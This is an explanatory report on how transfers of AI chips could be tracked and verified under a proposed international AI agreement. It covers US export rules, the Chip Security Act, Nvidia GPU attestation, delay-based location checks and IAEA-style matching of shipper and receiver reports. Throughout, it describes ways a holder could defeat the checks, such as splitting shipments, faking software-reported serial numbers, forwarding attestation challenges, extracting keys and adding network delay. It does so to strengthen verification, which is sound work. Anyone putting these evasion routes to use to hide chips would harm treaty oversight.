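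It is less clear whether small lots need notice. The notice rule applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips", and the article on new production forbids the sale or transfer of AI chips unless the technical body authorises and tracks it. However, the explanatory notes describe a looser approach for chips outside covered clusters. States would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but according to the notes, the draft stops short of formally registering and tracking all such chips and sales.

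The difference would matter if someone divided up a large shipment. The 100 servers in the example could go to 50 addresses, two to each, and no address would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. The draft prohibits states from splitting up clusters to evade the rules and from rotating small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring. Enforcing that ban requires recognizing that 50 small deliveries came from one batch, which is much easier if all 50 require notice.

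The definitions are also a poor fit for chips in transit. Three eight-chip servers on a pallet in an airport warehouse share a location, so under a literal reading they are a covered cluster outside a declared facility. The drafters evidently intend approved transfers to be lawful and new chips to be monitored from the factory until installation. An annex could resolve the conflict by treating chips under an approved transfer as declared until the receiver reports them. "Transfer" also needs a definition, since it is not among the 20 terms the draft defines. As written, a sale that leaves the chips in place needs the technical body's authorisation, but it would not change any of the details required in the register, which do not include the owner's name.

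### Registries that rely on sellers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report. This is practical because there are far fewer producers than buyers, and producers already keep sales records. The reports would also give some indirect confirmation of receipt. If a producer reports selling 800 chips to a distributor and the distributor later reports reselling the same 800, the distributor has in effect acknowledged that they arrived.

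A data centre that keeps its chips is not a producer, seller or reseller, so nothing in that list requires it to confirm what arrived. Yet this final delivery matters most for an agreement on AI, because chips are only useful once installed. The draft superintelligence agreement includes registers of installed chips by serial number, but it leaves open how the receiver would confirm a particular delivery. A registry that collected sellers' reports and also required each data centre to confirm deliveries by identifier would fill both gaps.

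### The US rule of November 2026

US export law is the main existing source of transfer reports for AI chips. It covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, in which the end user or end use changes within a foreign country. A sale between two companies inside the United States falls into none of these categories, so a treaty that covered domestic transfers would need reports that export controls do not produce.

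The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, which the bureau considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. No licence is required if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and "certain reporting requirements" are met.

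According to Morrison Foerster, the party sending the chips (the exporter, reexporter or transferor) must do that reporting. Neither the summary of the rule nor the law firm's overview mentions a receipt filed by the buyer. If the buyer isn't exempt, the seller needs a licence, but the application is also the seller's account. So the rule should give the US government more information about where chips are supposed to go, but no buyer's record to check against the seller's.

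The rule also requires a licence when the sender knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. Each H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft treaty's limit for a covered cluster. The 800 chips in the hypothetical shipment would slightly exceed the licence threshold if they were H100s and all served such customers.

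This control applies even to chips that stay where they are. If a data centre starts serving such customers above the threshold after the original export, the change of use can require a licence. Morrison Foerster note that this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing these services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, is exempt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) adds that this exemption depends on reporting.

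Malaysia's trade ministry, quoted by EconoTimes, said that permits introduced in July 2025 cover high-performance US AI chips exported from Malaysia or moved through it. In principle, the US and Malaysian governments could subtract the chips that left under these permits from those that US exporters sent to Malaysia, and the remainder should still be in the country. But this comparison could not distinguish a crate lost on the way into Malaysia from one in use there, because the two sets of records cover separate journeys.

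### Conditions placed on the receiver

Some US arrangements put obligations on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended an existing programme to data centres in specified destinations. The government approves the end user in advance, so it deals directly with the chips' recipient and could require reports of each arrival as a condition of approval.

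The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further, requiring some large operators to notify the bureau 60 days before moving chips between certain countries. Such a reporting duty for moves within one company is rare, and the notice period is more than four times that in the draft treaty. The condition still appears in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade rules website, which last checked it in August 2026. But the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November.

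Individual licences can still carry similar terms. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes the administration as promising "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licences to certain Middle Eastern countries. That phrase doesn't specify whether the seller or the data centre must report. Under a January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reviews exports to China of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that the United States has a sufficient supply of the product.

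### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on chips after they leave the country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating its inclusion in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and a final text was expected in December.

Under the committee's version, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. The Commerce Department would choose the type, which could be software or hardware that checks a chip's location, or "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. The November rule lacks a count at the receiving end that does not come from the seller, and such an audit could supply one.

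The count is less useful if the data centre knows when it will happen. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so a data centre could move incriminating equipment away before the auditors arrive. It could also borrow chips to fill a gap, unless the auditors checked identifiers. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, but this objection doesn't depend on a fine point of law. The wording allows random inspections, so the Commerce Department could fix the problem when it implements the act.

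The bill also requires a rule under which the Bureau of Industry and Security must be informed, but only when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. This saves paperwork, but unless the bureau also collected the audit results, it could not distinguish a site where every check succeeded from one where nobody had checked. A separate clause would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify a treaty.

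The deadlines are longer than in the bill's first version, from May 2025. The Commerce Department would now have one year, instead of 180 days, to require the basic mechanisms and set up the reporting of failures. It would have two years to assess more advanced mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to another two years to do so. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, caused the delays. Companies have a practical case for more time, since new hardware features take time to design and test. That case is weaker for on-site inventories, which need auditors and access but no change to the chip.

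### One missing server under each set of rules

Suppose the 800 chips go from the United States to a Malaysian data centre with a US parent company, and one server with eight chips disappears on the way. Under the November rule, the exporter reports the sale of 800 chips. The data centre might complain to the seller, but the reporting condition does not give the US government a second count. A registry that collected reports only from producers, sellers and resellers would also lack the data centre's count.

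An audit under the Chip Security Act could find the gap, but it would count all the chips at the data centre, not just this delivery. If the site already held 1,000 chips, the auditors would find 1,792. They would need the records of all earlier shipments to know that the total should be 1,800, and the chips' identifiers to trace the shortage to a particular shipment.

If both countries belonged to the draft superintelligence agreement, the US register would drop 800 serial numbers and the Malaysian register would add 792. Because the two governments would report independently, the technical body could identify the eight missing chips without visiting either site, but it might have to wait up to 90 days for the reports. If the same server had disappeared between two data centres in Malaysia, a single government would have compiled both entries.

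## How a chip is identified: labels, electronic serial numbers and attestation

A register can reveal missing chips only if the receiver took its identifiers from the chips that arrived, not from the shipper's list. Where a receiver of uranium would weigh a drum and sample its contents, a receiver of AI chips can count crates, read printed labels, collect serial numbers through the server's software, or have each chip sign a reply with its secret key. The methods that give better evidence take more work.

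### Crates, labels and serial numbers

Counting 100 crates takes a few minutes and no tools, but the receiver then has to assume that each crate contains a server with eight genuine chips. An intact seal makes this more likely, though it is only evidence that the contents haven't changed since the crate was sealed.

Staff have to open the servers to read the labels. Nvidia (2023) states that each of its graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip it sells for AI) has a visible printed serial number and a barcode. On a card that plugs into a slot, the label is near the mounting bracket. Eight-GPU servers usually hold their GPUs on one large board, under heat sinks, so technicians may have to slide out the whole assembly. Scanning the barcode avoids typing errors, but anyone with a label printer can copy a label, so a dummy server with copied labels could pass this check.

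The same number is available electronically. Nvidia's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, can list the serial numbers of all the GPUs in a server with one command, but the server needs power, an operating system and Nvidia's driver. In some servers, a management controller (a small separate computer for remote administration) can also list the numbers, but Nvidia warns that other servers have no controller or have one that can't do this. Once the servers are running, an operator could collect all 800 numbers with a script. To read them electronically in the hypothetical shipment, the receiver would have to set up a test bench on day 17 or wait for installation on day 30.

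Nvidia's manual for the tool describes the serial number as unique and immutable, but an inspector reads it through software that the holder controls. Someone could alter that software to display any number, or present an old list as a current one. Inspectors could reduce this risk by starting the server from their own disk.

The table compares these kinds of evidence with attestation. It uses illustrative guesses for the time each check takes: ten seconds to count a crate, 15 minutes to open a server and scan its labels, and 20 minutes to connect a server to a test bench and start it.

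| Evidence | What the receiver learns | What it has to assume | Staff time for 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate count | 100 crates arrived | Each crate contains the listed server | 17 minutes |
| Printed labels | 800 listed labels arrived | Each label is on the right chip | 25 hours |
| Electronic serial numbers | The software printed the 800 listed numbers | Nobody altered the software | 33 hours |
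| Attestation | Holders of 800 certified keys replied | The keys are secret and the maker is honest | 33 hours, plus a network connection |

Unpacking and starting the servers takes most of the 33 hours, so a receiver that waits until installation can collect the electronic evidence with little extra work. A receiver in a hurry could test ten randomly chosen servers in a little over three hours, but would have only a 10% chance of finding a single substitute in the shipment.

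### How attestation works on the H100

Nvidia publishes few specifications for the security features of its GPUs. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed how they work on the H100 from patents, presentations and experiments with the open-source part of the driver. Attestation involves these steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses in the silicon. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
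2. When the GPU starts, permanent boot code checks the first piece of firmware and measures the chip's security fuses. The GPU uses these measurements to derive a second pair of keys for signing reports, and signs a certificate for the new public key with its identity key.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. They lead from the reporting key to the GPU's identity and on to Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself. The verifier substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
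4. The verifier checks the signatures in the chain and asks an Nvidia online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
5. The verifier supplies a fresh random number, known as a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report that includes the nonce and 64 records of its firmware and settings. Each record contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia publishes in signed files.

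If r is the nonce, m the set of records and k the secret reporting key, the reply has the form:

- reply = r, m, Sign(k; r, m)

Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but making one requires k. The nonce prevents a holder from reusing a recorded reply after selling the chip, because the old reply contains the old r. Nvidia's switch trays, which link the GPUs in its GB200 racks, accept Nvidia's standard 256-bit nonces, which have about 10^77 possible values, far too many for a holder to collect replies in advance.

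The revocation service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In the sample in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the response is valid for one day, so a verifier that stored it could accept a certificate for up to a day after Nvidia revoked it. If chips disappeared in transit, a verifying body could ask Nvidia to revoke their certificates, and any later attestation would fail. Certificate authorities can also place a certificate on temporary hold, which might suit a crate that is only late. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the reference for its attestation results, includes a warning for certificates on hold. Neither revocation nor a hold would stop a stolen chip from computing, and a thief who never connected the chip to a verifier might not notice either one.

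Checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the chip. Intel offers a verification service that forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error instead of a result. The nonce may also expire if the delay is long. A registry would have to record such a failure as a missing reading and try again before treating the chip as missing.

### What a valid reply leaves open

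Nvidia's reference lists every field in an attestation result. The fields cover the nonce, certificates, hardware model, a device identifier, firmware versions and whether debugging is on. No field records the chip's location, its owner or the serial number printed on its board.

The missing serial number complicates reconciliation because the warehouse reads printed serial numbers on day 17, while a remote check on day 30 returns device identifiers. Matching them requires a record of which serial number belongs to which identifier. Without that record, 800 valid replies would show that the receiver has access to 800 genuine chips, but these might not be the 800 that the shipper sent. The server's software can display both the serial number and the identifier, but no signature connects them. It is better to record the link at the factory, before the chips change hands.

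A chip can reply from anywhere with a network connection. If the receiver had sent the chips on to another building, it could forward the verifier's challenge there and return a valid answer. An inspector at the rack could make this much harder by disconnecting the outside network before sending the challenge.

The GPU's signature also does not show that the rest of the server is original. Large systems therefore give other components their own keys. On a GB200 switch tray, Nvidia provides separate attestation for the management controller, a programmable logic chip, the processor's firmware, the network switches and the software that starts the operating system. If all of these attestations are valid, the components are probably genuine, but they could still be in different trays.

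The process also depends on the key staying secret. Gu and colleagues explain that Nvidia's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, because such attacks are considered highly impractical. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about a dishonest administrator, but a state trying to hide thousands of chips would have more money and time. If it extracted a key, another machine could answer in that chip's place. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research.

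### Trusting keys from a rival state

A verifier that accepts Nvidia's root certificate also has to trust Nvidia not to issue false chip certificates. Nvidia could, by choice or under government compulsion, certify a key that exists only in ordinary software. Suppose a US operator hid eight of its 800 declared chips. With eight false certificates, a program could respond in place of the missing chips, and a Chinese verifier would count 800. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates of real chips in China, making an honest operator appear to be missing chips. A US verifier would face the same problem with chips from a Chinese maker.

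The trust must also extend to factories. For one type of certificate on its switch trays, Nvidia has an intermediate certificate authority at its headquarters and issuing authorities at each manufacturing site. A foreign state would find it hard to confirm that none of these authorities had ever issued a certificate for a nonexistent chip.

States that host foreign chips may also suspect that the checks do more than they are supposed to. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025) noted that Nvidia's work on location checks had prompted scrutiny in Beijing. Publishing the monitoring software's code helps with this concern but doesn't reveal what the chip's own firmware does.

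One proposed remedy is to let several authorities certify the same chip. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for this, with contributors from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. When a device arrives, its owner issues a new certificate for one of the device's keys. Later verifiers can rely on the owner's certificate instead of the maker's. A device can hold certificates from several authorities, so under a treaty the verifying body and both rival states could each issue one.

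Some devices also let the owner burn a random value into the chip on arrival and derive a new key partly from that value, so someone who copied the factory secret earlier could not reproduce the new key.

According to the draft, an owner still has to trust the maker's certificate system when issuing its own certificates. For a treaty, inspectors could be present at the factory for that step. Several sections of the draft are still unwritten, and it does not cover revocation. Hardware support varies even among Nvidia's products. The ConnectX-9 network card accepts customers' certificate chains, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, but Nvidia does not support outside certificates on the external security chips in its switch trays.

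Another approach is to rely less on keys in the GPU. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that international inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, examine them for tampering and set up cameras. This could start almost immediately with current technology, but the parties would have to agree to admit foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. A suspicious state can examine a simple device more easily than a GPU with tens of billions of transistors. Cankaya is developing a system for rival states that could be added to existing hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* presents it as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

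### Chips, boards, servers and racks

A chip sits on a board, the board goes into a server and the server goes into a rack. Each level can have its own identifier.

| Level | Identifier | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Secret key, with a public device identifier | Electronically |
| Board or module | Serial number | Printed label or electronically |
| Server | Server maker's serial number | Usually a printed label or the management controller |
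| Rack or chassis | Chassis serial number, with slot and tray positions | Electronically on some systems |

Nvidia's manual lists two identifiers for the GPU itself, a UUID (a long unique code) and a 64-bit device number. The UUID does not appear on any label, so warehouse staff can't check a list that contains only UUIDs. Several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, so a list of serial numbers could have fewer entries than there are chips. A transfer report that gave both UUIDs and serial numbers would avoid these problems.

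A Blackwell GPU (the generation after the H100) can also report the serial number of its chassis, along with its slot and tray, according to Nvidia's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t*. This would help an inspector find a particular chip among thousands. However, the attestation result does not include the chassis number, so software could falsify it. The latest version of the result has an optional field for the GPU's connections to network switches, which could help show which chips are being used together.

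A repair can change the identifier at one level and leave the others alone.

| Repair | GPU identity | Board serial number | Server serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a GPU module | New | New | Same |
| Solder a different GPU onto the old board | New | Same on the label | Same |
| Move the modules into a new server | Same | Same | New |
| Replace a fan or power supply | Same | Same | Same |

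A registry that tracked only servers would not record the first two repairs. After the third, it would list an unknown server and show a known one as missing, even though the same eight chips were still running. A registry that relied on board labels would also be wrong after the second repair, because the old label would now be on a different GPU.

The GPU's own identity is therefore the best main entry in the registry. The registry could attach dated board, server and rack numbers to it and update them after each repair. Technicians already use some of this information. In Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on locating failed GPUs, the technician matches the faulty GPU's serial number or UUID to a slot in the server. A repair report could also record the replacement GPU's identity and where the old one went. If technicians filled in the report by hand, they might copy the wrong number,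 so the registry would still need a fresh attestation from the new GPU.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already checks the identity of many GPUs remotely. An operator installs a small program, or agent, on its servers to send data about the GPUs to an Nvidia cloud service. The service is mainly for maintenance, such as spotting overheating and failing parts, but it also runs attestation daily or on demand. It is free and generally available to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The agent's code is public, and Nvidia describes the agent as read-only.

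Attestation through Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide confirms that the software supports Hopper, the H100's generation, but without attestation. If the 800 hypothetical chips were H100s, the operator could monitor them through Fleet Intelligence but would need Nvidia's separate attestation tools to get signed proof of identity.

Nvidia first presented the software as optional. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported on 30 November that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use it to prove where their GPUs are. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the checks are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

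The requirement could give the bureau some of the evidence from receivers that its reporting rules lack. But the operator installs the agent, so a GPU that the operator never connects will not appear in the Fleet Intelligence inventory. An auditor would have to compare that inventory with the list of chips shipped to the customer to notice the gap. The data also goes through Nvidia, which sold the chips, so a treaty's verifying body would probably want to receive the signed replies directly and check them itself.

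Nvidia's announcement of the general release gives no figure for how accurately the software can locate a GPU. In an earlier Reuters report, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025), an Nvidia official said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services.

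The industry has disagreed about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him they could do it. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds is stronger evidence than Foster's account that the company considers at least a basic location check workable.

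### Locating a chip by timing its replies

In a delay-based check, the servers that time a chip's signed replies stand in known places and are called "landmarks". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the fact that signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance D in kilometres is:

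- D = 200 × T

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after four milliseconds. The one-way time is about two milliseconds, so the chip is at most 400 km away. That rules out China but not Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 km from Singapore. Measurements from several landmarks give several circles, and the chip should be somewhere in the area where they overlap.

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. In one example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and conditions. GPS is much more precise but easier to fake, and its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

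A later proposal with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how such a system could work. The landmarks first measure how long messages take to travel between them, to learn how delay relates to distance in each region. Each landmark then contacts the chip, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest response time, since congestion can only add delay. Most GPUs can't run the exchange alone, so the server's main processor has to pass on the signed messages, and it must not be able to copy the GPU's key. The proposal cites errors of around 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. Those figures come from research on locating ordinary internet-connected computers, so the accuracy for AI chips in data centres still needs testing.

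IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is low by the standards of export enforcement. However, a chip at its declared location may still fail the test. To rule out tricks with radio or satellite links, a verifier can assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, but ordinary replies then often arrive too late to prove that a chip is nearby. After a moderate amount of experimentation, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Better calibration could reduce that share, and the later proposal would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days.

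A dishonest holder can add delay, which enlarges the area where the chip might be. A verifier can set a time limit and treat the chip's location as unproven if the reply is late. Holders with unusually fast private connections are harder to counter, and IAPS expects technologically advanced adversaries could still manipulate the results. It considers the method more useful for showing that a chip is outside a restricted country than for finding its exact position.

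For a transfer between two companies, the exact position often matters more. If the receiver's data centre and a second building are 40 km apart, a signal in fibre crosses the gap in 0.2 milliseconds, a delay that normal variation in internet traffic could easily hide. A delay check on day 30 might show that the 800 chips had reached the right region, but not which of the two buildings they were in.

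Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks first to detect anomalies, then following up with video or on-site inspections. In a video inspection, an auditor directs the operator's staff around the site and could ask them to read out particular serial numbers. This costs less than a visit, but the operator could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. If the chips could plausibly be in either building, an inspector would have to check in person.

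## Matching the shipper's and the receiver's reports

The verifying body gets the shipper's and receiver's reports of a transfer separately, sometimes weeks apart and from different governments. Before it can compare them, it has to establish that they describe the same shipment. The IAEA calls this transit matching and has long done it for nuclear material. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, states that the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 nuclear transactions each year, of which about 500,000 were transfers. The IAEA's software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers, but only 25% of the foreign ones.

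A failed automatic match does not mean anything is missing. IAEA staff try to pair the remaining reports by hand, and if they can't, they question the state and may send inspectors. Gilligan and colleagues don't give the split between domestic and foreign transfers. If one transfer in ten were foreign, staff would have to match more foreign transfers by hand each year (37,500) than domestic ones (22,500).

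The IAEA does not appear to have published a newer matching rate, but its reporting system has improved. In June 2022 the United States decided to send its nuclear reports through an IAEA web portal that warns users about likely errors and omissions and returns feedback almost immediately. *Safeguarding the IAEA Communications Process* (Dessaules, Begley and colleagues, 2023) reports that false matching errors, which staff had spent time investigating, have fallen significantly since then. Some states still send declarations on paper, and *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) mentions new document-processing software that helps staff enter them.

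### Why foreign transfers are harder to match

In a domestic transfer, both sites report to the same national authority, usually under the same rules. The authority can pair the reports and query any errors before the IAEA sees the reports. In a foreign transfer, the two authorities may have different duties. *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (Gilligan, Oakberg and Whitaker, 2014) explains that states with comprehensive safeguards agreements must declare their transfers, while nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily. A shipper may therefore report a transfer that the receiver chooses not to report. Even when both report, the voluntary scheme doesn't require all the data fields that the matching software needs.

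Some fields are optional even under the compulsory rules. According to *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018), an importer that doesn't know which foreign site sent the material may enter only the country. If that country has 20 sites, the software has to find the right shipment among all their exports. States also use two report formats. The older one dates from the 80-column cards of the early 1970s and allows eight characters for a batch name, while the newer one has fields of variable length. A receiver using the older format might have to shorten a shipper's batch name, so the names in the two reports would differ.

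Batch names also cause trouble because receivers often use their own. The IAEA encourages receivers to report the shipper's batch name as well, with varying success. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness of IAEA Safeguards*, suggest linking batch names to container numbers, which states did not have to report. A uranium cylinder, for example, keeps its number whatever the receiver calls its contents. A server's serial number could serve the same purpose for chips.

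In February 2016 Oak Ridge invited officials from the United States, Canada, Japan, the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate, to work through difficult cases about a fictional state called Neptune. In one case, Neptune reports an export and the IAEA replies that the code for the foreign recipient belongs to a decommissioned facility. One wrong code like this can leave two entries open, because the decommissioned facility can't report a receipt and the real recipient's report doesn't match any shipment. A chip registry could catch the mistake by checking the receiver's code when the advance notice arrives, before the chips ship.

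In another case, Neptune reports an export and learns two weeks later that the ship had mechanical trouble and came back without making the delivery. Neptune's report was correct when it was filed, but the receiver will never file a matching one. If the shipment contains chips, the shipper should record their return as a second transfer rather than delete the shipment, and should read the identifiers again because the crates have spent two weeks in other people's custody.

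Gilligan and colleagues complain that some transfers stay unmatched for months, years or even decades, and become harder to resolve with time. Their remedies include a permanent email address for matching questions, so that the IAEA can still reach the right office after an official leaves. They also suggest publishing the number of unmatched transfers by country, which might embarrass governments into resolving them. They conclude that inaccurate reports delay matching more than late ones do.

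An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by requiring every party to file the same fields by the same deadlines. If the states with the most chips could choose which transfers to report, as nuclear-weapon states can, the foreign matching rate might be no better than the IAEA's, however good the chips' identifiers were.

### Should the receiver copy the shipper's figures?

Gilligan and colleagues advise receivers to report a receipt with the shipper's batch name and quantities and to submit corrections later, in line with the IAEA's reporting rules. The software can then pair the reports even when a plant receives several similar drums a week, and the receiver can report promptly instead of waiting for laboratory results.

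However, the first match shows only that the receiver had the shipper's figures. A receiver files no correction if it measures the drum and finds no difference, or if it never measures the drum at all. The IAEA's measurement codes can help identify copied figures. In an example from Cain and colleagues, a reactor that receives a fuel assembly reports the manufacturer's weights under the code for another site's figures. Software that pairs this entry with the manufacturer's is comparing the manufacturer's weights with a copy of them.

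Gilligan and colleagues don't mean copying to replace measurement, since they also want reports to reflect physical reality and receivers to make appropriate checks. But a busy receiver has less reason to revisit a transfer once it has matched. The US rule that importers complete both halves of the transfer form creates a similar problem, and it also appears in NRC's *§ 75.34 Inventory change reports*. The two halves can agree regardless of what arrived, so only a report from the exporting country provides an independent check.

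With chips, there is much less reason for the receiver to copy the shipper's data, because two correct readings of a serial number are identical. The receiver needs to copy only the transfer number, which links the reports, and can read the chip identifiers itself.

The receiver could still acknowledge the delivery quickly. On day 15 of the hypothetical shipment, the warehouse could send the transfer number and a count of 100 crates. The list of chips would follow on day 18, and the attestations after installation on day 30. The registry would need to show "acknowledged" and "matched" as separate results, or someone could mistake a crate count for proof that 800 chips had arrived.

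### What each report should contain

An IAEA inventory change report already has most of the necessary fields. The table adapts them to chips.

| Field | Nuclear equivalent | Shipper enters | Receiver enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer number | Batch name | A new number | The shipper's number |
| Sites | Material balance areas, from and to | Both site codes | Both site codes |
| Dates | Date of inventory change | Dispatch | Arrival and opening of crates |
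| Servers | Container number, where reported | Serial numbers | Serial numbers as read |
| Chips | Number of items | GPU identity, board number and server | The same, as read |
| Source of each identifier | Measurement basis | Scan, software, attestation or copy | Scan, software, attestation or copy |
| Condition | Material description | Working or faulty; seal numbers | Working or faulty; seals intact or broken |
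| Report and entry number | The same | Shipper's own series | Receiver's own series |
| Correction to | The same | Number of the earlier entry | Number of the earlier entry |

The chip field is far more detailed than the item count in a nuclear report, because a count can't reveal a substitution. The report should also record the source of each identifier separately, because a receiver might scan the server numbers but copy the chip numbers from a packing list, and a single code for the whole report would hide that difference.

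Reports this long need electronic filing. The IAEA's older format holds at most 99 entries per report, so a list of 800 chips would take nine reports. Software can also reject a report with an empty field or an impossible serial number before the verifying body receives it.

### From shipment to server to chip

Matching could proceed in three steps:

1. **Shipment.** The software looks for two reports with the same transfer number and sites. If the number is wrong or absent, it searches for server serial numbers that appear in both reports.
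2. **Server.** It compares the lists of servers. If one server is absent, that accounts for eight absent chips at once.
3. **Chip.** It compares the chips in each server, then looks for any leftovers in the other servers, in case a technician moved them. Finally, it searches the whole registry for identifiers that appear at another site.

Matching by server first helps staff work out what happened, even though a computer could compare 800 identifiers directly in a fraction of a second. Eight chips missing from one server suggest a lost crate, while one chip missing from each of eight servers suggests that someone opened the servers.

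| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Matched | Both reports list the chip, and it gives a valid attestation |
| Identity unconfirmed | Both reports list the chip, but it has not given a valid attestation |
| Missing | The shipper lists the chip, but the receiver's completed report does not |
| Undeclared | The receiver lists the chip, but the shipper does not |
| Duplicated | The identifier appears twice in one report, or at two sites at once |
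| Late | The deadline has passed without a receiver's report |

"Late" applies to the whole transfer, because the registry can't identify missing chips until it has the receiver's report to compare with the shipper's list. "Undeclared" applies only to the shipment, so an undeclared chip may be properly registered at another site. In that case, the registry also marks it as duplicated until someone explains how it moved.

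A duplicate can also come from a scanning mistake. If a technician scans one label twice and misses the next, the list for a shipment of 800 items will have 800 lines but only 799 different identifiers. The software should therefore count different identifiers instead of lines.

### When 800 chips leave and 799 arrive

Suppose the shipper lists 800 chips in 100 servers and the receiver finds 799. All the crates arrive and all 100 server numbers match. The chips in 97 servers match too, but servers A, B and C have problems. Server A contains three chips that are not on the shipper's list and lacks three that are. Server B has an empty slot. In server C, four chips have the right labels but fail to give valid attestations.

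| | Shipper lists | Receiver finds | Matched | Identity unconfirmed | Missing | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 servers | 776 | 776 | 776 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Server A | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Server B | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Server C | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 799 | 792 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The counts differ by one, although seven chips are unexplained and another four are unconfirmed. The reason is that the difference in counts is a net figure:

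- shipper's count − receiver's count = missing − undeclared = 4 − 3 = 1

The three undeclared chips offset three of the missing ones in the totals. An accountant who saw only the totals would look for one lost chip, and might find the empty slot in server B and conclude that it explained the whole discrepancy.

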